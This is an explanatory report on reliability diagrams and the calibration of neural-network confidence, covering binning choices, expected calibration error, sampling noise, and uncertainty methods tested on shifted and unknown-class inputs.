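# Reliability diagrams and the calibration of uncertainty methods on out-of-distribution inputs

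## What are calibration and out-of-distribution inputs?

A reliability diagram plots how often a model is right against how confident it is. Machine-learning researchers use it to judge whether people can trust the probabilities attached to a model's answers, and to compare methods of producing those probabilities. Many of these comparisons use inputs unlike the ones the model learned from, because trustworthy probabilities are most useful and hardest to get on such inputs. Understanding the comparisons requires knowing what a model's confidence is, what it means for confidence to be calibrated, and what it means for an input to be "out of distribution".

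### From scores to confidence

Most of the models in these comparisons are classifiers, neural networks that assign an input such as a photograph to one class from a fixed list. For each class *k* the network computes a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>*, known as a logit. Scores can be any real numbers, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

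Here *K* is the number of classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse, and gives one photograph the scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat". Its confidence is the largest class probability, 0.84.

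This arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.84 is the true chance that the photograph shows a cat. The formula forces the probabilities of the listed classes to add up to one, so even a photograph of a teapot has all its probability split between cat, dog and horse. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn against reading the softmax output as a measure of how certain a model is, and sketch a two-class case in which the model gives one class a probability of 1 for an input far from all the training data.

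### What calibration means

Whether 0.84 deserves belief is an empirical matter, and calibration is the name for the property at stake. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident at that level if only 65 are correct, and underconfident if 90 are.

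The definition considers only the top label, the class the model chooses, and ignores how the model spreads the remaining probability. A stricter version requires every entry of the probability vector to match the frequency of its class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) explains that the top-label version is easier to estimate from data but is a weaker condition, since reducing the vector to one number loses information. Terminology also varies. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses "confidence calibration" for the definition above and "top-label calibration" for a version that must also hold separately for each predicted class. Suppose a model answers "cat" in half of its 0.6-confidence predictions and is right 90% of the time, and answers "dog" in the other half and is right 30% of the time. These predictions are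 right 60% of the time overall, so they satisfy confidence calibration, even though 0.6 is far from the model's accuracy on either class.

Calibration is also separate from accuracy, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A model that is right 60% of the time and always has confidence 0.6 is calibrated but not very useful. Accurate but poorly calibrated models turned out to be common. Guo and colleagues trained a 5-layer network of a 1998 design and a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples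 correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, and the extra confidence carries over to new inputs where the network makes mistakes.

The probability in this definition is taken over a population of inputs and labels, which Guo and colleagues write as a joint distribution. The equation has no meaning until that population is specified, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. Suppose a model classifies street photographs, and its answers with confidence 0.8 are right for 90% of daytime photographs and 50% of night ones. If three quarters of these answers in a test set are for daytime photographs, their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the confidence. If only one quarter are, the accuracy drops to 0.6, even though the model is the same and each photograph keeps its label and confidence.

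### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs in any way between training and test. For calibration, it helps to split this broad category in two, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) does in a large comparison of uncertainty methods.

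A *shifted input* is one whose correct label is still among the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each. A blurred photograph of a cat should still be labeled "cat", so researchers can measure how often the model classifies such photographs correctly.

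The correct label for an *unknown-class input* is not among the network's classes. To test this case, Ovadia and colleagues showed the same networks photographs of house numbers. Every available label, such as "cat" or "truck", is wrong for these photographs, so they looked at how confident the networks were rather than measuring accuracy on the house numbers alone.

Papers use "OOD" for both shifted inputs and unknown classes, and the more technical names only partly remove the ambiguity. Shifted inputs are usually called *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Unknown classes are usually called *semantic shift*, but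 definitions of that term vary. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels and links it to unseen classes. Taken literally, that definition would also cover a test set with the same classes in different proportions, such as one with more cats.

Usage of the term "OOD" also differs between research areas. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), work on "OOD detection" mostly means spotting unknown classes, whereas work on "domain adaptation" and "domain generalization" deals with shifted inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) criticizes OOD detection benchmarks for not specifying which type of shift they are meant to capture. In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues train a classifier on ten newsgroup topics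 and label posts from ten other topics "shifted", though by their own definition these are unknown-class inputs. When a calibration result is described only as "OOD", readers have to check what the test inputs were.

### Why confidence should hold up on unfamiliar inputs

People usually want calibrated confidence so they can decide when to trust the model and when to hand the case to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis network that hands control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Gal and Ghahramani mention a post office that sorts letters by zip code and leaves the uncertain ones to a human.

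If the model's confidence is calibrated, the hospital can use it directly to set the threshold for such a rule. Suppose a doctor's review costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic diagnosis costs 20. At confidence *p*, leaving the case to the model has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − *p*), so review has the lower expected cost when *p* is below 0.95. If 800 of 1,000 scans clear this threshold with an average confidence of 0.97, the hospital should expect about 24 errors among those 800 from a calibrated model.

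Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the images look slightly different. Suppose the network's confidence stays the same, but its accuracy on the scans above the threshold falls to 85%. The 24 errors become 120, and no doctor reviews any of those scans. If confidence had fallen along with accuracy, more scans would have dropped below 0.95 and gone to a doctor, which would have taken more staff time but led to fewer missed diagnoses. Ovadia and colleagues ask roughly this of a good method. As inputs shift and accuracy falls, the model should become less certain at the same rate, so that the people and systems relying on it can adjust.

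A scan that shows a disease missing from the model's list is harder to handle, because every automatic answer is wrong. The model is then useful only if its confidence is low enough to trigger the review.

Some decisions depend only on the order of the confidences, so they don't require calibration. If the hospital's doctors could review exactly 200 scans a day, it could send them the 200 with the lowest confidence. But to use a fixed threshold, or to promise anything about the error rate on scans handled automatically, the hospital needs confidences that are calibrated on the scans it actually receives.

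### Where the confidence comes from

This report discusses six ways of obtaining a confidence. The simplest uses a single plain network, trained in the ordinary way, and takes its largest softmax probability as the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues call this method "vanilla". It requires no extra computation and is the baseline for the other five.

Temperature scaling corrects the plain network after training. It divides all the scores by a single positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

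$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With *T* = 2, the cat photograph's scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The answer is still "cat", because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change their order, so the method cannot change a model's accuracy. Practitioners choose *T* by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held back from training, which is the sum of −log(probability given to the correct class) over those examples.

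Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature. With it, Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error (an average gap between confidence and accuracy) of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back examples used to set the temperature come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and a temperature that suits clear photographs may not suit blurred ones.

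The other four methods all average the class probabilities of several networks, and differ mainly in how they obtain the networks. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. For example, if one of two networks gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives "dog" 0.9, neither class can average more than 0.5. Ideally, the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, but nothing guarantees this. If they all make the same mistake with high confidence, their average will also be confident.

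Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network to produce the predictions of several. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, and practitioners normally stop using it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani keep using it, run the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and average the results. The method needs no additional training but does need repeated passes; Ovadia and colleagues used 128 per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

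A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each network on the full dataset, starting from different random weights and with the examples in a different random order. They recommend five networks by default, which takes about five times as much training as a single network. Ovadia and colleagues used ten.

Variational Bayesian networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, learn a mean and a spread for every weight, which about doubles the number of parameters. Each draw from these distributions gives a complete network, and the prediction is an average over draws. The learned distributions are an approximation, because exact Bayesian inference would weight every possible network by how plausible the training data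 make it, which is infeasible for networks of practical size.

SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights a network passes through during training. To collect these weights, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, continue training an already trained network at a high constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving. They then sample networks from the Gaussian and average the predictions. The comparison by Ovadia and colleagues covers the other five methods but not SWAG.

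## How is a reliability diagram drawn and read?

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began to publish precipitation probabilities across the country in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). A 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, so testing such forecasts takes many days. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid tests forecasters' calibration over the long run, where about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% should happen. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", which gave the diagram its name. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programs that human forecasters could achieve reliability.

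Accounts of the diagram's origin differ. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites Murphy and Winkler, whereas *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, who published a paper on comparing forecasters in 1983, with popularizing it. In machine learning, the usual reference is a 2005 paper by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who found that the neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used the same kind of diagram to show that newer networks were not. According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, their paper set off a surge of interest, and researchers have proposed about ten new calibration metrics a year since. Some papers still draw the diagram exactly as Guo and colleagues did,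 including *Socrates Loss* (2026).

A weather diagram follows one fixed event, such as rain, and compares its forecast probability with how often it happens. The later diagrams of Guo and colleagues follow the event "the model's answer is correct", whichever class the model predicts. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, point out that the calculation is the same for both. It needs only a probability for each event and a record of whether the event happened.

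### Drawing the diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher runs the model on a labeled test set and records the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Finding the accuracy at each level of confidence requires a group of answers, since a single answer is only right or wrong. But confidence varies continuously, so few answers share exactly the same value. The researcher therefore groups answers with similar confidence into bins.

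Guo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width. With *M* = 5, the bins run from 0 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. For each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* that contains any predictions, they calculate the accuracy and the mean confidence:

$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{R_m}{|B_m|} \qquad\qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i}{|B_m|}$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of predictions in the bin, *R<sub>m</sub>* is the number of right answers among them and *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the model's confidence on input *i*. The left-hand formula gives the bin's accuracy, which is the share of right answers, and the right-hand one gives its mean confidence. Each bin gives one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The last step is to add the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.

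Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images, and five bins of width 0.2 give these results:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

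The diagram has three points. The one at confidence 0.55 lies on the diagonal, and the other two lie below it, so the model is overconfident in its more confident answers. The left side of this type of diagram is often empty because the largest of *K* probabilities that add up to one cannot be smaller than 1/*K*. A two-class model, for example, never has a confidence below 0.5.

The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the gap between accuracy and confidence. For an overconfident model, a given gap means a larger relative increase in errors at high confidence. At confidence 0.95, a calibrated model would make 25 errors in 500 answers, while a model with a gap of 0.10 would make 75, three times as many. At confidence 0.6, the same gap would raise the error rate only from 40% to 50%.

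### From the diagram to a single number

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the *n* predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.065. Papers often multiply the result by 100, so 0.065 may appear as 6.5% or 6.5. Kängsepp and colleagues prefer to take the E in ECE to mean "estimated", because the number comes from a finite test set and only approximates the model's true calibration error.

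The vertical bars in the formula make every gap positive, so ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had 240 right answers in the 0.75 group instead of 210, the accuracy there would be 0.80. The point would move from below the diagonal to above it, but the gap would still be 0.05 and the ECE would still be 0.065. The remedy would change, because lowering every confidence would make that group more underconfident. This is one reason to print the diagram as well as the number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) includes diagrams for all its models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because they show calibration over the whole range of confidence.

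An average can also hide a large gap in one bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.10.

### The confidence histogram

In the example, half of all the predictions lie in the bin with the largest gap, but the three points do not show this. Readers can see it in the confidence histogram, a bar chart of how many predictions fall at each level of confidence. Guo and colleagues print the histogram above the diagram, and other papers place it below. Guo and colleagues warn that a reliability diagram alone cannot be used to estimate how many predictions are calibrated.

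Another model could have the same three points, and therefore the same curve, but the opposite distribution of confidence: 500 predictions at 0.55, 300 at 0.75 and 200 at 0.95. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.035, a little over half the earlier value, because half of its predictions are in the bin where confidence matches accuracy and only a fifth are in the bin with the largest gap. Someone who saw only the two curves would conclude that the models were equally well calibrated.

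The opposite mistake is to give too much weight to a point because it is far from the diagonal. Suppose one bin lies 0.3 below the diagonal but holds only 5 of 1,000 predictions. It adds only 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 to the ECE, even though it may be the most visible feature of the plot. Its position is also unstable, since one more correct prediction among the five would raise the point by 0.2. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* also warns that sparsely filled bins can make a diagram misleading.

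Meteorologists knew about such problems decades before Guo and colleagues drew their diagrams. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) praise the diagram as easy to produce and clearly defined, but note that ambiguity has long been known to arise from the distribution of forecast probabilities and the choice of bins. A histogram shows the distribution but doesn't resolve the ambiguity caused by the choice of bins.

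### Equal-width and equal-count bins

There is no agreed way to choose the bins. Kängsepp and colleagues report that papers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, with either equal widths or equal counts. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, as in the example above. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their widths vary.

Equal-width and equal-count bins can give very different diagrams for a model that is usually very confident. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put all 8,000 into the last bin, which becomes a single point on the diagram. Ten equal-count bins hold 1,000 predictions each, so the diagram has eight points above 0.9, where most of the predictions are, but only two below. The choice of bins can change both the shape of the curve and the ECE, so a diagram is hard to interpret unless the paper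 describes its bins.

Papers sometimes use similar names for different binning schemes. Kängsepp and colleagues use "equal size" for bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, use "equally sized bins" for bins of equal width. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) uses the term "adaptive binning", which usually refers to bins with equal numbers of predictions.

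Another approach lets the data determine the bins, so nobody has to choose how many to use. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) presents the CORP diagram, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises and fits the best curve that obeys this rule. The fitting method, isotonic regression, sorts the predictions by confidence and merges neighbors whenever accuracy would otherwise fall. If five answers in order of rising confidence are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the method merges the second and third into one bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and the fitted accuracies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The curve provably approaches the true one as the test set grows, provided that the predictions and outcomes all come from one fixed distribution.

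### Bars and lines

Many papers draw each bin as a bar whose height is the bin's accuracy, while others connect the points with a line. Lane plots the same 500 simulated predictions both ways and finds the line easier to inspect, although bars are slightly more common.

In either form, some papers place each point at the center of its bin instead of at the mean confidence, which can change how calibrated the model looks. In the worked example, the centers are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while the mean confidences are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Plotted at the centers, the accuracies of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 would lie 0.05 above the diagonal, on it, and 0.05 below it. The calibrated group would look underconfident, the 0.75 group would look calibrated, and the top group's overconfidence would appear half as large. Lane recommends plotting at the mean confidence for this reason.

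A bar spans the whole bin and has no single horizontal position, so readers can easily misjudge the gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency. Kängsepp and colleagues give the example of a bin from 0 to 0.1 with a mean predicted probability of 0.02, in which the event happens 8% of the time. The gap is 0.06, but a reader who compares the bar with the diagonal at the bin's center sees a gap of only 0.03. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions in this bin average 0.08 would have the same bar.

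One solution is to draw the gap itself. Guo and colleagues add red bars between accuracy and confidence, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* marks the error with red boxes. Kängsepp and colleagues propose a "tilted-roof" diagram, in which the top of each bar is parallel to the diagonal. The vertical distance between the roof and the diagonal is then the same everywhere in the bin and equals the estimated gap. If the predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the total area between the roofs and the diagonal would equal the ECE. Real confidences rarely are, so the histogram is still necessary.

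### Top-label and per-class diagrams

The diagrams so far are top-label diagrams, which use only the probability of the class the model chose. Lane describes this form as the most common, and as the only one possible when a classifier reports a probability only for its top answer.

A per-class diagram follows one class, such as "cat", and uses the probability the model gives to that class for every input, including the inputs it labels "dog". The vertical axis is the share of inputs that really are cats. The condition behind it, as Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write it, must hold for every class *k* and every probability *t*:

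$$P(y = k \mid f(x)_k = t) = t$$

Here *f*(*x*)<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability the model gives to class *k* for input *x*. A model with 100 classes therefore needs 100 diagrams, and most of the predictions in each will be near zero. But errors on different classes can no longer cancel, as they did in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example. Lane adds that some decisions depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. A doctor may want to know whether 5% of patients given a 5% probability of cancer actually have it, even when the model's top answer is "healthy", and a top-label diagram doesn't show this.

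In a per-class diagram, a point above the diagonal means that the class occurs more often than predicted, and a point below it means that the class occurs less often. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* describes a diagram of predicted probability against the fraction of positive labels and calls every point above the diagonal underconfident, but the model can be overconfident in its answer at such a point. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.1 on a set of days, and it rains on 20% of them. The point lies above the diagonal, but the model is overconfident because its answer, "no rain", has confidence 0.9 and is right only 80% of the time.

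Lane describes a rarer variant, the grouping diagram, which splits the predictions in each bin of a top-label or per-class diagram into two groups according to features of the input. The split is chosen to make the two groups' accuracies differ as much as possible. This can reveal a bin that lies on the diagonal only because the model is overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another.

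### When overconfidence lies above the line

Some papers plot the gap directly. Maddox and colleagues, who introduced SWAG, put confidence minus accuracy on the vertical axis and replace the diagonal with a horizontal line at zero. The three points of the worked example would be at 0, +0.05 and +0.10. Overconfidence appears above the line, the reverse of a standard diagram, but the figures are still called "reliability diagrams". A reader who applied the standard rule would mistake the most overconfident method for the most underconfident one.

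Maddox and colleagues chose this format because they found it gives a better picture of how a network's confidences are distributed. They split the test data into 20 bins "uniformly based on the confidence", which could mean bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of predictions. Equal numbers would fit their reason better, because the points would then cluster where the predictions do.

The labels on a reliability diagram can also be wrong. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates miscalibration with three diagrams. In the arXiv version of January 2022, panel (a) is labelled "Underconfidence" and panel (b) "Overconfidence", but the caption describes panel (a) as an overconfident classifier, with accuracy smaller than confidence, and panel (b) as an underconfident one. The main text does not resolve the contradiction,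 because it uses "under-confident" both for accuracy above confidence and for accuracy below it. Readers can resolve it by checking the plotted values. If the axes are the standard ones and a bin at confidence 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.7, the model is overconfident in that bin.

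## When is a gap from the diagonal more than noise?

### From one bin to the whole diagram

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with confidence 0.9. On average 18 of them are right, but the number varies from one test set to the next, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin do not always give ten heads. The standard error measures how far a bin's observed accuracy typically strays from its true accuracy. For a bin of *n* predictions with true accuracy *p*, it is

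$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.9, the standard error of a bin's accuracy is about 0.067 for 20 predictions and about 0.013 for 500. In the bin of 20, a perfectly calibrated model gets 16 or fewer right (an accuracy of 0.8 or less) about 13% of the time, so a gap of 0.1 is weak evidence of overconfidence. In the bin of 500, the same gap is more than seven standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

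The ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, so chance errors above and below the diagonal cannot cancel. In the bin of 20, the average size of the gap from chance alone is about 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have a measured ECE of about 0.05 on a test set of 300 predictions that filled 15 such bins. With 500 predictions in each bin, it would be about 0.01.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated this effect with realistic confidences. They took the confidence distribution of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, made the simulated model perfectly calibrated, and drew 200 predictions at a time. Across a million repetitions, the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically far above zero. In a related simulation with 5,000 predictions, it could still be off by 2 percentage points. Their version of the ECE is the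 square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight.

This inflation shrinks as the true miscalibration grows. If a bin truly lies 0.2 below the diagonal, noise moves its point up about as often as down, so the average measured gap stays near 0.2. If the bin truly lies on the diagonal, noise in either direction widens the gap. Noise therefore raises the ECE of a well-calibrated method more than that of a badly calibrated one, which makes the two look more alike than they are. The inflation also depends on how the confidences are distributed. With 200 predictions, Roelofs and colleagues found that a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%.

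A test needs many predictions to detect a small calibration error reliably. In one analysis, which allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, the error had to exceed 10% to be reliably detected with fewer than 500 predictions. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions.

Sampling noise is the biggest problem on small out-of-distribution test sets. Distorted copies of a standard test set are as large as the original, but a hospital with a new scanner may have only a few hundred labeled scans. A good method also becomes less confident on shifted inputs, and accuracy estimates are noisier at middling confidence. With twenty predictions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.11 at confidence 0.6, compared with 0.067 at 0.9. A method that correctly lowers its confidence can therefore have a more ragged diagram than one that stays overconfident.

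### How the bins change the curve and the ECE

Wide bins are less noisy because they hold more predictions, but they can hide real miscalibration. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 1 holds 250 answers at confidence 0.85 and 250 at 0.95, and 90% of each group are right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its point lies on the diagonal. Splitting the bin at 0.9 would give one point 0.05 above the diagonal and another 0.05 below it. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, since using fewer bins makes the results steadier but more distorted, and using more leaves few predictions in each. In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the ECE could be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

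Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) show in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the ECE can depend heavily on the number of bins. They ran an 18-layer network on the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet and computed a version of the ECE that weights each bin by its width. On the full set, the result stayed fairly stable as they raised the number of bins from 8 to 1,024. They also examined five single classes of 1,300 images each, including night snakes, wild boars and sunglasses. For all five, the ECE varied greatly with modest changes in the number of bins. They point out that because this choice is arbitrary, an analyst can use it to fudge the result, deliberately or not.

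A larger test set does not help if the number of bins grows just as fast. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues simulated calibrated and miscalibrated models with 16 predictions in every bin. The ECE was about the same for both, no matter how many predictions they added, because the noise within each bin never shrank. They call this a "noise floor".

The placement of the bins matters too. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. When a model is very confident, few of its answers fall in the lower equal-width bins, so accuracy in those bins is hard to estimate. Roelofs and colleagues propose starting with two equal-count bins and adding more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next.

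They then used both versions of the ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three networks, while their own version did so for seven. Some of the literature on recalibration may therefore rest on choices that would have changed with different binning.

### Consistency bars

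A diagram is easier to judge if it also shows how much noise to expect. Bröcker and Smith's method, which they call consistency bars, simulates the results that a calibrated model would have produced. In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Keep the model's confidences, but set aside the record of which answers were right.
2. Draw a new record at random, in which an answer with confidence 0.9 is right with probability 0.9, and so on for every answer.
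3. Calculate the accuracy of each bin from the simulated record.
4. Repeat this many times, and draw a vertical bar in each bin that covers the middle 90% of the simulated accuracies.

For the 20 predictions at confidence 0.9, the bar runs from 0.80 to 1. For 500 predictions it runs from about 0.88 to 0.92. A point outside its bar would be unusual for a calibrated model.

A point inside its bar is weaker evidence of calibration, especially when the bar is long. If the true accuracy of the 20 predictions were 0.8 instead of 0.9, their point would still fall inside the bar about 63% of the time. It is also easy to mistake noise for miscalibration, because each bar applies to only one bin. With ten bins and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 65% chance of having at least one point outside its bar.

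The method works with any choice of bins, so it does not help a researcher choose them. It also assumes that the predictions are independent. Ovadia and colleagues made 80 distorted versions of each CIFAR-10 test photograph. Pooling them gives 800,000 predictions from only 10,000 photographs. A network that misclassifies one version of a photograph will often misclassify others, so bars that treat the predictions as independent would be too short.

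### Letting the data choose the bins

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, to illustrate the problem of choosing bins. The data are 92 daily forecasts from July to September 2016. For one statistical method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins look drastically different. Equal-count bins are often unstable too, typically because the same forecast value occurs many times at the edge of a bin.

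Their solution is the CORP diagram from the previous section, which sets its bins by isotonic regression. They draw it for three other forecasts: an ensemble of 52 weather simulations from the European Center for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a reference forecast based on past climate, and a statistical model called Logistic. On days when the ensemble gave rain a probability of about 17% to 38%, the fitted frequency of rain was 12.5%. For probabilities of about 40% to 81%, it was 48%.

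Dimitriadis and colleagues summarize the curve as a single number, which is how much the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) improves when they replace each forecast with its fitted value. The improvement was 0.066 for the ensemble, 0.022 for the climate forecast and 0.017 for Logistic. The ensemble's improvement is much larger than the others, but 92 days are a weak basis for ranking the other two. The fitted curve fits some of the noise in the data, so even a calibrated forecast would usually show some improvement.

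The CORP diagram can include a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows where the curve would fall if the model were calibrated. This band helps readers decide whether there is any miscalibration. A confidence band around the fitted curve shows where the true curve plausibly is, and so how large the miscalibration might be. Dimitriadis and colleagues use resampling to compute the bands for small data sets, and can use large-sample formulas for consistency bands in large ones. In their simulations, 90% bands were generally accurate or slightly too wide. Like consistency bars, the bands assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable.

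When every forecast has a different value, the error of the CORP curve shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as many predictions. The CORP curve was still closer to the true curve than binned curves were in almost all of the simulations. The exceptions had nearly horizontal true curves, for which using very few bins did slightly better. A model under severe shift might have such a curve if its accuracy hardly depends on its confidence any more.

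The assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises is also less safe on shifted inputs. Roelofs and colleagues make the same assumption in their binning rule, justifying it by the way networks are trained and treating shifts between data sets as negligible. Suppose a shifted test set contains 100 answers at confidence 0.7, with 70 right, and 100 at confidence 0.95, with 50 right. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both an accuracy of 0.6. The first group then looks overconfident, although it is calibrated, and the gap in the second shrinks from 0.45 to 0.35. A binned diagram drawn alongside would show the drop in accuracy from 0.7 to 0.5.

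### Smoothing the curve

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a moving average, in a method they call smooth ECE. To estimate accuracy at confidence *t*, they average the results of all the answers but give more weight to answers whose confidence is close to *t*:

$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t,\hat{p}_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t,\hat{p}_i)}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is its confidence. The weight *K<sub>σ</sub>* follows a bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that it stays within that range. The bandwidth *σ* sets the curve's width. Away from the ends, with *σ* = 0.1, an answer whose confidence is 0.1 away from *t* has about 61% of the weight of one exactly at *t*, and an answer 0.2 away has about 14%.

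A smoothed reliability diagram has no jumps at bin edges, so it is a useful check on a binned one. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) compares a smoothed diagram of bandwidth 0.1 with a binned diagram and finds that they mostly agree. A dip that appeared in only one of them would be suspect.

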